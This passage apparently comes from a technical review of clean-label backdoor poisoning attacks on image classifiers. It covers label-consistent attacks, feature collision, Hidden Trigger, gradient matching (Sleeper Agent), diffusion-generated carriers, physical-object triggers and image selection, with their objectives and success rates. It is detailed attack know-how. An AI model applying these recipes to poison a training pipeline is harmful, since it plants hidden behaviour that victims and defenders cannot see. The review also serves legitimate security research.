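Larger changes to the images made stronger backdoors. With deer as the target class, GAN images with τ below 0.2 did no better than the naive attack, while those with τ of 0.2 or more did much better once there were 300. The researchers tested adversarial perturbations with airplane as the target class, using ℓ2 budgets of 300, 600 and 1,200 and ℓ∞ budgets of 8, 16 and 32. With only 75 poisoned images, the two larger budgets for each norm gave success rates above 70%, compared with almost zero for the naive attack.

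The larger budgets also made the labels less believable. At the lowest budgets, the altered images did not look substantially different from the originals, even side by side. At middle budgets, images occasionally seemed to belong to another class. At the highest budgets, this happened often and the distortion was obvious. Tsipras and colleagues therefore settled on τ = 0.2 for the GAN and an ℓ2 budget of 300 for the perturbations. They report that every image they inspected at these settings matched its label, but they did not have outside observers check the images.

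At this budget, 75 perturbed images gave success rates above 50% for half of the ten classes. Twenty images gave no clear gain over the naive attack. GAN images usually beat the naive attack too, but by a smaller margin.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 87%, or 92% for networks trained with data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), except when the researchers poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. Because every training image of that class then carried the trigger, the network learned nothing else about the class and misclassified all of its images when the trigger was missing. Overall accuracy fell by up to ten percentage points, since the class was one of ten, and even a basic accuracy check would catch a drop that large.

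The researchers also repeated the loss-ranking test that had exposed stamped and relabelled images, using 300 of their own poisoned airplane images. The 20 training images with the highest loss under a small clean model included only one perturbed image, whose label looked correct, and no GAN images.

In these experiments the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had its training data, but not its trained weights. Tsipras and colleagues also tested weaker attackers. One used a surrogate model with a very different architecture, trained on CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes. Its perturbations were less effective but still worked far better than the naive attack. Another had no generative model and blended the pixels of each carrier with those of a CINIC-10 image. This was less effective than the GAN method but also beat the naive attack.

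### Fainter triggers in training, stronger triggers in use

A black-and-white square in the corner of every poisoned photograph looks odd even if the label is right. To make it fainter, Tsipras and colleagues added a fixed amount, the amplitude, to the pixels where the pattern was white and subtracted it where the pattern was black, rather than replacing all nine pixels. An amplitude of 255 reproduces the original pattern. They also tried amplitudes of 16, 32 and 64, with perturbed carriers and with dogs as the target class.

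The fainter triggers failed with 75 poisoned dog images but all worked with 300 or more. At 300, the attack's success rose steadily as the trigger amplitude increased from 16 to 32 to 64, but raising it to 255 made little further difference.

Data augmentation was a bigger obstacle, making the one-corner trigger nearly useless. A flip moves the trigger from the right corner to the left, and a crop can cut most of it off. The researchers therefore put the pattern in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the arrangement unchanged and a crop always leaves at least one corner intact. For the frog class, this gave success rates above 80% with 300 or more poisoned images.

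Without augmentation, a trigger in four corners did no better than a trigger in one, so the extra pixels alone do not explain the improvement. The four-corner trigger also worked better with augmentation than without. Tsipras and colleagues conjecture that flips and crops make the images harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the trigger, but they did not test this separately.

The complete attack used perturbed images with a faint trigger, of amplitude 16, in all four corners. Its success rate varied considerably between classes. When the researchers tested the same networks with the trigger at full amplitude, it almost always succeeded in cases where the faint trigger had worked more than 20% of the time.

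The linear model in the previous section predicts this kind of effect, because the score rises in proportion to the trigger's strength. Raising the amplitude from 16 to 255 multiplies the change to each pixel by up to 16, or by less if the pixel reaches pure black or white. The faint trigger may have moved most test images part of the way to the target class but only a fifth of them over the boundary. A defender who tested the model with the trigger found in the training data would badly underestimate the backdoor.

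Yang and colleagues found the same gain with a different attack of their own, which adds a faint checkerboard to the whole image. After training on 20 images with a trigger of 4/255, a network gave the target class for 37.47% of test images at that strength and for 95.92% at 10/255. But strengthening the trigger does not help if the network never learned to respond to it. When they trained a network on 20 label-consistent poisons, making the trigger one and a half times as strong changed the success rate from 0.57% to 0.52%.

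Amplification suits an attacker who expects people to inspect the training data but not the inputs to the finished system, because someone checking those inputs could notice the conspicuous pattern.

### Difficulty or conflict

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the network learns the trigger because the images carrying it are hard to classify without it. A bird photograph can be hard to classify because its bird features have faded or because frog features now compete with them. If near-boundary poison works because of conflicting labels, competing features should help the attack much more than faded ones. Two experiments in the study are relevant to this prediction.

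In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 300 automobile images and tracked the network's loss on them throughout training. With the trigger in place, the loss was similar to that on clean images and often much lower. When they removed the trigger, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network was fitting these images almost entirely through the trigger. The other nine classes showed the same pattern.

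This may be because, once the network has learned the trigger, the poisoned automobile images produce almost no gradient, so training does little to teach the network what an altered automobile looks like.

The experiment confirms that the network relies on the trigger, but a carrier with faded features could produce the same result. The exact loss would be more informative. A network with no evidence favouring any class would give each of the ten classes a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. A loss far above that would suggest evidence for another class. Tsipras and colleagues did not use the loss to distinguish these cases.

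Their other experiment comes closer. Before adding the trigger to dog images, they added Gaussian noise instead of a perturbation, changing each pixel value by a random amount. The noise had a standard deviation between 1 and 256. A little noise made the attack somewhat stronger, but a lot made it much weaker, even though dogs are surely harder to recognise in very noisy images than in slightly noisy ones.

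The 2018 manuscript explains this by what the trigger has to overcome. In use, the attacker puts the trigger on a clear photograph of something else, so it must outweigh a strong signal for the wrong class. Suppose a score is positive for "bird" and negative for "frog", the trigger adds the same amount to the score of every image, and the network learns only as much of the trigger as it needs to give each poisoned image a score of at least 1. The result depends on what the rest of the picture contributes:

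| Carrier labelled "bird" | Score without the trigger | What the trigger must add | Score of a clear frog (−3) with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bird | +3 | 0 | −3 (frog) |
| Bird lost in noise | 0 | 1 | −2 (frog) |
| Bird with added frog features | −3 | 4 | +1 (bird) |

When noise makes a bird image hard to classify, even a weak association between the trigger and the bird label is enough for the network to fit it. If the image contains frog features, the network has to learn an association strong enough to outweigh them, which the attacker needs later. On this account, conflicting features matter more than difficulty. This would also explain why GAN images made weaker poison than perturbed ones, since Tsipras and colleagues describe the GAN images as blurry and without strong features of any class.

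The study does not rule out another explanation for the noise result. All the noisy training images were dogs, so heavy noise was a sign of the label "dog". A network could learn to respond to the noise and ignore the trigger, and the attack would then fail on test images without noise. The gain from a little noise is also hard to explain by conflict alone, because random noise does not favour any particular wrong class. This suggests that some difficulty helps even without deliberate conflict.

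The GAN experiments include a useful control, though the researchers do not describe it as one. At τ = 0, a carrier is a degraded copy of the original with nothing mixed in from another class, and the attack was no better than the naive one. The attack improved only at τ of 0.2 and above, when the images had moved some way towards the other class, so loss of detail alone was not enough to improve it. But images with a higher τ are presumably also harder to classify, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of that difficulty from the effect of moving towards the other class.

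Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) provide evidence from outside the study in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, using poisoned images that the MIT group had released. They took an eighth of the clean CIFAR-10 training set, added growing numbers of GAN-made poisons to one class, and measured accuracy on clean images. Accuracy rose on the poisoned class and fell on the other nine. With dirty-label poison, accuracy fell on the class whose images had been relabelled and hardly changed on the others.

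Jin and colleagues suggest that the network had begun to mistake other classes for the poisoned one because the poison contains some of their features. If images labelled "airplane" look partly like birds, the network will start to mistake some real birds for airplanes. This fits the idea of conflicting features and is hard to explain by faded ones. A simpler possibility is that the poison enlarged the class, to as much as double its original size, and a network trained on more airplanes may label more images "airplane" whatever the extra images look like. Adding the same number of clean airplanes would have tested this.

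These experiments favour conflicting features over difficulty alone as the explanation, but they are not decisive. None of them compares two sets of carriers that are equally hard for a clean network to classify, where one set has features from other classes and the other is only missing features of its own class. Raising ε does not separate the two explanations, because it increases both the loss and the resemblance to other classes.

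### How the attack has held up

Success rates in later tests of the label-consistent attack have ranged from under 1% to 100%. Most of this variation comes from differences in the trigger, the number of poisoned images and how the victim trains the model.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested it with 500 poisoned images, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and the one-corner trigger. In each of 100 trials they trained a new network and checked whether it misclassified one triggered image. The attack succeeded in 86 trials. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

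| Change to the set-up | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 80% |
| Trigger of 5 × 5 pixels | 97% |
| Trigger of 8 × 8 pixels | 100% |
| A different pattern of the same size | 2% |
| Budget of 8/255 | 10% |
| Data normalisation and augmentation | 1% |

Tsipras and colleagues had already found that augmentation defeats a one-corner trigger, and had introduced the four-corner version for that reason, so the last row is less damaging to their attack than it looks. The drop at 8/255 is also hard to interpret, because Schwarzschild and colleagues applied the limit to the finished image, trigger included, so the smaller budget weakened the trigger along with the perturbation. More surprisingly, the backdoor almost disappeared when they used a pattern from another attack, shrunk to the same three-by-three size. Making the carrier images hard to classify is evidently not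 enough to make a network learn any trigger placed on them.

They also varied the size of the training set while always poisoning 1% of it. The attack succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images out of 20,000, 30% with 300 out of 30,000, 68% with 400 out of 40,000, and 92% with 500 out of 50,000. The poisoning rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well this attack will work.

The label-consistent attack did poorly when Yang and colleagues compared it with several newer attacks in 2026. With 20 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, it succeeded 0.57% of the time, consistent with the original study, where 20 images had not been enough either. When they ran each attack at its own published settings with 500 images, the label-consistent attack reached 23.12%, the lowest of the ten, while the other earlier attacks scored between 50% and 95%. The original results would suggest a much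 higher success rate, but the MIT researchers published several trigger amplitudes and both one-corner and four-corner versions, and their results depended heavily on which they used.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) tested methods of repairing backdoored models. For this attack, they poisoned 2,500 images, half of the target class, using perturbations of up to 8/255 in ℓ∞ norm and a full-strength trigger in all four corners. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) tested its defence against the attack with 300 and 1,250 poisoned images, or 0.6% and 2.5% of the training set. The original results and those of Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest that the attack can work if the attacker supplies hundreds of images of one class and chooses a prominent trigger that survives data augmentation.

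The label-consistent attack is also slow to prepare. Yang and colleagues measured how long each attack took to generate its poison on a single graphics card, including any surrogate training. On a 100-class set of larger photographs, the label-consistent attack took at least 100,000 seconds, or more than a day, while their checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second.

Newer results also show that the naive attack can succeed. Yang and colleagues' method is naive in the sense used here, because it adds a fixed pattern to randomly chosen, otherwise untouched images of the target class. Twenty such images were enough, whereas the MIT researchers' corner square had failed on most classes with 1,250. Altering the images that carry the trigger is one way to make a network learn a trigger that it would otherwise not learn. Other attackers select images that are already hard to classify, or focus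 on designing the trigger.

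## Matching features and gradients instead of pixels

The label-consistent attack pushes a bird photograph away from other birds, but not towards any particular image. Other attacks alter a correctly labelled image until its features, or its effect on training, match those of a chosen image, such as a frog carrying the trigger.

### Making one image collide with another

This approach began with an attack on single test images. Shafahi and Huang pick a test image t that they want a network to misclassify, such as a fish, and a carrier image b from the class they want it assigned to, such as a dog. They then search for the poisoned image

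p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the list of features in the network's last hidden layer. The first term draws the features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps the pixels close to those of the dog. A larger β gives a more convincing dog and a looser match. The search alternates between a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and a step that moves the pixels part of the way back to the carrier.

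People label the poisoned image "dog", but a clean network classifies it as a fish, so its loss is high. Training lowers the loss by moving the boundary until the poisoned image is on the dog side. The real fish is not in the training data, so it has no label of its own to keep it on the fish side, and it also ends up on the dog side if it is close enough to the poisoned image. Suppose the last layer computes the dog score minus the fish score as a sum of the features with weights w. If this difference is m for the poisoned image, and the fish is at distance d from it in feature space, the difference for the fish is at least m − ‖w‖d.

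Shafahi and Huang tested this on a network that had already learned to classify photographs, retraining only its last layer on 900 dogs and 900 fish. The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, each aimed at a different test image. The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, but overall accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. The attack still succeeded every time when they limited the change in each pixel value to 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. The setting favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one.

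This is still targeted poisoning, not a backdoor. Unlike the two-point argument, it relies on the poisoned dog being close to an image outside the training set, so that both receive the same label. Clean fish near the poisoned dog make the attack harder, because separating them from it requires larger weights, which make the bound m − ‖w‖d fall faster with distance.

One experiment fits this account. When Shafahi and Huang attacked the 50 airplanes that a network classified correctly but with the least confidence, they succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for random airplanes. They describe the 50 as outliers, far from other airplanes in the training set. But low confidence also means that these images were near a boundary, which would make them easier to move across it.

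Because the victim's features may differ from the surrogate's, *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) optimises the poison on several networks at once. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attack also uses several poisoned images, which form the corners of a shape in feature space with the test image inside it. The last layer's score for any point inside the shape is a weighted average of its scores at the corners, so a last layer that puts every corner on the dog side must put the test image there too.

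### Hiding the trigger

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor by replacing the single test image with images that carry a trigger. They paste the trigger on a source-class image to get s′, take a carrier b from the target class, and look for the image z that solves

minimise ‖f(z) − f(s′)‖² subject to ‖z − b‖∞ < ε.

They usually set ε to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, and the victim doesn't see the trigger until the attacker uses it.

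If the poisoned images were matched to only one triggered image, the attack would work only on that image, with the trigger in that position. Saha and colleagues therefore draw new source images at every step and paste the trigger at random positions. They pair each triggered image with a poisoned image that is nearby in feature space, then reduce the distance within each pair. This spreads the poisoned images over the region of feature space that triggered images occupy.

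The main tests used pairs of classes from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to tell the two classes apart. The training set had 800 clean images of each class, plus 100 poisoned images that the attacker added to the target class. The trigger covered less than 2% of a test image. On source images with the trigger, the poisoned model averaged 43.7% accuracy over ten pairs, compared with 98.7% for a clean model. With only two classes, every error on these images is a success for the attacker, so the attack success rate was 56.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.3% to 98.2%.

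Saha and colleagues also ran the dirty-label attack from *BadNets* in the same setting, and it did little better:

| Poisoned images | Success with false labels and visible triggers | Success with Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| 400 | 77.7% | 78.6% |

The similarity arises because the last layer receives only features when the earlier layers are frozen. A bird with exactly the features of a triggered frog is then the same training example as a triggered frog mislabelled "bird", so Hidden Trigger is in effect a dirty-label attack in feature space.

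The poisoned birds lie near clean frogs in feature space, so the attack fits the description of close examples with conflicting labels. However, the results provide no evidence that greater closeness makes the attack stronger. Accuracy on triggered images fell by 53 points for pairs of dog breeds and 55 points for random pairs, such as a coffeepot and a deerhound, even though two dog breeds should be closer in feature space. Enlarging the trigger from 15 to 60 pixels across raised the success rate from 37% to 88%, although a larger trigger presumably moves features further from those of clean frogs.

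The regularised model of the trigger's slope predicts this effect of size. If the trigger has the same strength α in training and in use, it raises the score by 2φα²/(λ + φα²), which grows with α. Saha and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a large trigger sometimes covers the object.

The attack is harder when the trigger must work on many source classes. With 20 classes and 400 poisoned images, it succeeded 69% of the time for a single source class but 31% when the source could be any of the other 19. Triggered images from 19 classes are too varied for a small set of poisoned images to match. In *MEGATRON*, Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, and optimised the trigger as well as the poisoned images. They report success rates of up to 96%.

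### When the victim trains the whole network

Feature collision is much less reliable when the victim also trains the earlier layers. Shafahi and Huang showed why by tracking one poisoned frog image while they retrained a small CIFAR-10 network, starting from trained weights and letting every layer change. Before the retraining, the frog's features overlapped with those of the airplane they wanted misclassified. Afterwards, the frog's features were back with those of other frogs, while the airplane's were still with those of other airplanes. A feature collision exploits a mistake in how the early layers process an image, and training on the correct label corrects that mistake.

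To prevent this, they blended a faint copy of the test image, at up to 30% opacity, into each of about 50 different carriers. The network then had trouble finding features that separated the test image from all of them. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time when the aim was to have a bird classified as a dog. The last layer's boundary moved by only a fraction of a degree, but the network began to give the test image the features of the other class. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes poisoning differently, as the boundary shifting to take in the poison.

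Hidden Trigger weakens in the same way. In a version of the attack that matched features from an earlier layer, retraining three layers instead of one lowered the success rate from about 50% to 35%. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested Hidden Trigger on a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training set poisoned by changes of up to 16/255. The attack succeeded 3.5% of the time.

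The failure is more severe in some networks than in others. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) used the *Poison Frogs!* objective to poison 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained networks from scratch. The attack succeeded 1.25% of the time on a ResNet-18 and 52.5% of the time on a six-layer network. They allowed changes twice as large for the smaller network, so its simplicity may not fully explain the difference.

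### Matching gradients

Geiping and colleagues controlled how a poisoned image changes the network's weights, rather than where it lies in feature space. An attacker who could add mislabelled data would insert the chosen test image with the wrong label, and the gradient of its loss would push the network towards that label at every step. A clean-label attacker can't do this, but can alter correctly labelled images so that their gradients push in nearly the same direction.

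Let g_goal be the gradient of the loss on the test image with the attacker's label, and g_poison the total gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attacker chooses perturbations within the budget to minimise

1 − (g_goal · g_poison) / (‖g_goal‖ ‖g_poison‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the expression is zero when they point the same way. The expression ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training and would be very hard to match throughout.

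A small training step of size η down the poison's gradient changes the attacker's loss by about −η(g_goal · g_poison), so the loss falls whenever the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees. Geiping and colleagues proved a version of this for the gradient of the whole training set. If the angle between that gradient and g_goal always stays below 90 degrees by some fixed margin, and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step until its gradient approaches zero, so a victim who trains normally also trains the network towards the attacker's goal.

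The gradients may not always align, because the attacker matches them at one set of weights, taken from a clean surrogate, while the victim's weights start at random and keep changing. In a test on a ResNet-18, the average cosine similarity between the gradients still stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data, whereas on clean data it became negative after an early phase.

In a network's last layer, an example's gradient is its error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the label) multiplied by its features. The cosine between two gradients is therefore the cosine between the error vectors times the cosine between the features, so gradient matching in this layer depends on how well both the errors and the features match. Suppose a network gives a triggered frog probabilities of 0.01 for bird, 0.98 for frog and 0.01 for airplane, and the attacker wants it classified as a bird.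 A poisoned bird with probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has an error vector whose cosine with the triggered frog's, computed with the label "bird", is 0.99. If the network mistakes the poisoned bird for an airplane instead, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the cosine is only 0.60. In this layer, the best single poisoned bird has the features of a triggered frog, and the network mistakes it for a frog.

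Gradient matching includes every other layer too, so it takes account of how the poison will change the features. The poisoned images only have to produce the right gradient together, so none of them has to collide with the test image in feature space. When Geiping and colleagues looked at the features in a trained victim network, the poisoned images were spread out like clean ones rather than gathered around the test image. This is weak evidence that the images did not collide in the features the attacker started with, since training can undo a collision.

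Gradient matching made a ResNet-18 misclassify the chosen image 90% of the time when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with changes of up to 16/255. Data augmentation reduced success from 100% to 32.5% when the poison was made without allowing for it, but success was 91% when the poison did allow for it. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set with changes of up to 8/255 succeeded 80% of the time. Preparing the poison took less than four hours on one graphics card. The researchers estimated that MetaPoison, an earlier method that simulates steps of the victim's training, would have taken more than 500 days.

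### A hidden trigger that survives training from scratch

Like *Poison Frogs!*, *Witches' Brew* attacks chosen test images, so it is not a backdoor attack. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri and colleagues turn it into one by changing the goal. They average the attacker's gradient over many source images that carry a small coloured patch and are given the target label. They then perturb images of the target class so that their gradient matches this average. They do not add the patch to any training image.

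They also retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times while preparing the poison, so its weights stay closer to those of the victim's model. This raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 63% to 85%. Choosing carriers with large gradients gave a similar gain.

Souri and colleagues achieved the 85% against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They had poisoned 500 images, which made up 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class, with changes of up to 16/255. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, almost the same as without poison. Success fell to 72% with 250 poisoned images, 50% with 100 and 25% with 50. On ImageNet, they succeeded 44% of the time after poisoning 0.05% of the training set, which would be half of the target class if all 1,000 classes were the same size.

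The attack's success also depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim. Poison prepared on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time against other kinds of network, while poison prepared on several kinds at once averaged 54% against a kind not used to prepare it.

In one experiment, Souri and colleagues drew the poisoned images from all ten classes and kept their correct labels. The attack succeeded 42% of the time with 500 poisoned images and 67% with 1,500, even though altered ships labelled "ship" should contribute little if a backdoor needs "bird" labels close to triggered frogs.

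This suggests that gradient matching can plant a backdoor without that conflict, but the target class was still one of the ten classes. If the poisoned images were spread evenly, about 50 of the 500 were from the target class, and 50 such images had achieved 25% by themselves. An experiment that excluded the target class would be a better test.

### Generating the carrier image

Perturbing an existing photograph limits the attacker to images near that photograph. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) instead creates base images better suited to the attack, using a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the method steers the image towards the target class and, much more weakly, towards a low gradient-matching loss. It then applies the perturbations from *Sleeper Agent*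 and keeps the images with the lowest loss.

The gains were largest when the attacker could supply only a few images. With 25 poisoned CIFAR-10 images (0.05% of the training set), the attack succeeded 13% of the time with ordinary carriers and 35% with generated ones. With 50 images, the rates were 29% and 48%. Generated carriers also raised Hidden Trigger's success rate from 1.5% to 17.6% against a network that the victim had fine-tuned.

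Human annotators assigned 96.8% of the generated carriers to the intended class, compared with 93% of real CIFAR-10 photographs. However, they saw the carriers before the final perturbation. The budget of 16/255 limits only that perturbation. Generation can change anything about the picture as long as it still looks like a bird, so the budget understates the attacker's freedom. To generate the carriers, the attacker needs to train a diffusion model on all or much of the victim's data.

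### Real objects as triggers

A coloured patch is easy to add to a digital file but awkward to use in front of a camera. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses everyday objects as triggers. In its scenario, an employee puts on sunglasses and a face-recognition system identifies the employee as the chief executive. The attacker photographs the employee wearing the sunglasses, then perturbs training photographs of the chief executive without sunglasses.

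A later version, Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. It compares gradient matching with a form of feature matching that brings the average features of the poison close to the average features of the triggered photographs. Hidden Trigger matches individual pairs instead. The victim starts with a pretrained network and retrains every layer. The attacker knows the network's architecture and poisons 10% of the target class, or about 30 images, with changes of up to 16/255. Success rates were:

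| Trigger | Gradient matching | Feature matching | Mislabelled photographs of the real object | Mislabelled images with the object pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
| Fake beard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball (cat as koala) | 75.3% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone (cat as red panda) | 61.5% | 32.2% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

Dao and colleagues suggest that the pasted triggers failed because the network memorised one fixed picture, whereas a real tennis ball varies in size, position and lighting. Retraining every layer does not always defeat feature matching. In a similar test with the tennis ball, Hidden Trigger succeeded 1.1% of the time and the averaged version 57.5%. These victim models started with pretrained weights, which probably kept their features closer to the surrogate's than training from scratch would have.

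Success comes at the cost of visible changes. In the 2024 experiments with sunglasses, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised gradient matching from between 0% and 51% to about 98% or more for four of five pairs of people. (The fifth was already at 98%.) But larger budgets left visible speckling on the faces. The AAAI study measured the trade-off for the tennis ball, with budgets on the 0-to-255 scale:

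| Share of target class poisoned | Budget 4 | Budget 16 | Budget 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2% | 16.5% | 36.5% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| 20% | 68.9% | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| 30% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 87.1% |

An attacker who can supply more images can make each change fainter. Poisoning 30% of the class with a perturbation budget of 4 worked better than poisoning 10% with a budget of 48. At the two highest poisoning rates, the largest budget worked less well than the middle one. Dao and colleagues suspect that large perturbations are noisy and make the trigger's features harder to learn.

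The perturbation's form matters as well as its size. In the 2024 study, Dao and colleagues replaced the strict pixel limit with a penalty on large changes and on sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In one comparison, the attack's success rate rose from 51.9% to 97.8%, and the poisoned photographs were closer to the originals by a standard measure of image quality. But the penalty allows some pixels to exceed the old limit, so the two versions did not have the same ℓ∞ budget.

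These backdoors can be imprecise. When the trigger was a fake beard, similar objects also activated the backdoor in about half of the source person's photographs, and the model classified 12.5% of photographs of other people wearing the beard as the target person. Adding a term to the attacker's objective to preserve other people's identities reduced that 12.5% to 3.9%, but hardly changed how often similar objects activated the backdoor.

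When Dao and colleagues amplified the perturbations, the outlines of sunglasses and beards appeared, so the training data did contain a faint trace of the trigger. To test whether perturbations with a budget of 32/255 also contained the source person's features, they relabelled the poisoned photographs as the source person, removed every real photograph of that person from the training set and trained a new network. It recognised the source person in 75% of the real photographs of that person and in none of 200 photographs of celebrities.

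This is direct evidence of conflicting labels in feature space. The poisoned photographs had one person's features but another person's name, and the training set for the actual attack also contained clean photographs of the first person. It is less clear whether closeness to the triggered photographs determined the strength of the backdoor. In a plot of the features, only some of the poisoned photographs were near the triggered ones. In a separate test, two defences removed 62% and 73% of the poisoned photographs but left the attack's success rate at 99.7%, while a third removed 97% and reduced it to zero. A few poisoned photographs were evidently enough, but Dao and colleagues did not check whether the remaining ones were those closest to the triggered photographs.

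## Choosing which images to poison

An attacker can also strengthen a backdoor by choosing which images carry the trigger. The simplest clean-label attack stamps the trigger on random images of the target class, but some of those images are much harder for a model to classify than others. If the target class is "bird", a blurred ostrich gives the model less evidence for its label than a robin on a branch, so the model is more likely to learn to rely on a trigger stamped on the ostrich. In one experiment, putting the same patch on 250 carefully chosen images instead of 250 random ones raised the attack success rate from 31% to 90%.

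Researchers describe the best images to poison as hard, unusual for their class, or near a decision boundary. These properties overlap, and papers often treat them as the same, but an image can have one without the others. Only nearness to a boundary directly involves other classes.

### Scoring the images

To find hard images, an attacker usually trains a surrogate model on clean data and gives every image in the target class a score. Five scores are common:

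| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss | −log p, where p is the surrogate's probability for the correct label |
| Gradient norm | The length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights |
| EL2N | The length of the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the label) |
| Forgetting events | How many times during training the model goes from classifying the image correctly to misclassifying it |
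| Nearest-neighbour distance | The average distance to the most similar images of the same class, in a pretrained network's features |

The EL2N score, which Paul and colleagues used to discard half of CIFAR-10, tends to rise as p falls, as do loss and gradient norm. Counting forgetting events can rank images differently. A bird that the model learns, forgets, relearns and forgets again has two forgetting events, but one that it always misclassifies has none, however high its loss. A high count therefore suggests that the image was near a boundary for much of training.

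Xia, Li and colleagues introduced forgetting events to backdoor research in *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They counted the events for each poisoned image, then removed poisoned images starting with the least forgotten. The attack success rate barely fell until they had removed about 40% of them. A follow-up, *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), reports that the network never forgot roughly 62% of the poisoned images, and that removing the often-forgotten ones weakened the attack most. Counting forgetting events is slow. In *Computation and Data Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Yutong Wu and colleagues matched or beat that method with a score based on the model's confidence, which takes only a few extra passes through the data.

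In *Not All Samples Are Born Equal*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2023) applied selection to clean-label attacks, choosing target-class images by loss, gradient norm or forgetting events. In *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the three scores on CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 images, or 10% of the target class. Their triggers were a small patch, a second picture blended into the whole image, and a reduced number of shades of blue.

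| Selection | Patch | Blended picture | Fewer shades of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 53.4% | 1.4% |
| Highest loss | 52.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% |
| Largest gradient | 52.6% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| Most forgetting events | 71.7% | 71.1% | 74.4% |

The choice of images to poison can evidently determine whether a network learns a trigger at all. The blue trigger did not work when the poisoned images were chosen at random, but it worked about three-quarters of the time when they were images the network had often forgotten.

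Forgetting events may have done better than loss because they pick out images near a boundary. Or they may just be a steadier measure of difficulty, since they cover all of training while the loss describes the model at one moment.

Selection helps less when the attacker poisons much of the class, because there is less to choose from. On CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, Wu and colleagues raised the patch's success rate from 7.5% to 59.4% by choosing the 100 most-forgotten images. With 250 images, half the class, the success rate rose from 51.5% to 79.7%. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) argues that selection can also improve attacks on text classifiers.

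### When the attacker sees only one class

Training a surrogate on every class requires data that an attacker may not have. In *Wicked Oddities*, Quang Nguyen, Nguyen Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues at VinUniversity in Vietnam consider a supplier who provides all the images of a single class, such as a plant that grows only in one region. The supplier knows nothing about the other classes or the victim's model.

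Their main method needs no training. The attacker runs each image x through a public pretrained network g and compares its features with those of its k nearest neighbours in the target class:

s(x) = average of 1 − cos(g(x), g(xᵢ)) over the k neighbours x₁, …, xₖ.

The attacker then poisons the images with the highest scores, which are least like the rest of their class. The researchers used 50 neighbours and two pretrained networks, one trained with labels (supervised) and one without (self-supervised). Alternatively, the attacker trains a surrogate model to tell the target class from unrelated photographs and picks the images with the highest loss.

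They tested these methods with three existing triggers: a BadNets-style checkerboard patch, a picture of Hello Kitty blended in at 20%, and SIG, a pattern of faint stripes. When they poisoned 5% of one CIFAR-10 class (250 images) and trained a ResNet-18, the success rates were:

| Trigger | Random images | Self-supervised features | Supervised features | Loss against unrelated photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
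| Patch | 30.8% | 86.2% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Blended picture | 28.9% | 44.6% | 47.7% | 43.0% |
| Stripes | 50.3% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 72.9% |

In a similar series of tests with the stripes, clean accuracy stayed between 94% and 95% whichever images the researchers chose. Selection also improved attacks on other networks. On a VGG-19, an older type of network, selection by self-supervised features raised the patch's success from 63.2% to 81.4%. With the stripes as the trigger, selection still raised success from 45.3% to 68.9% when the attacker had only a fifth of the target class's images.

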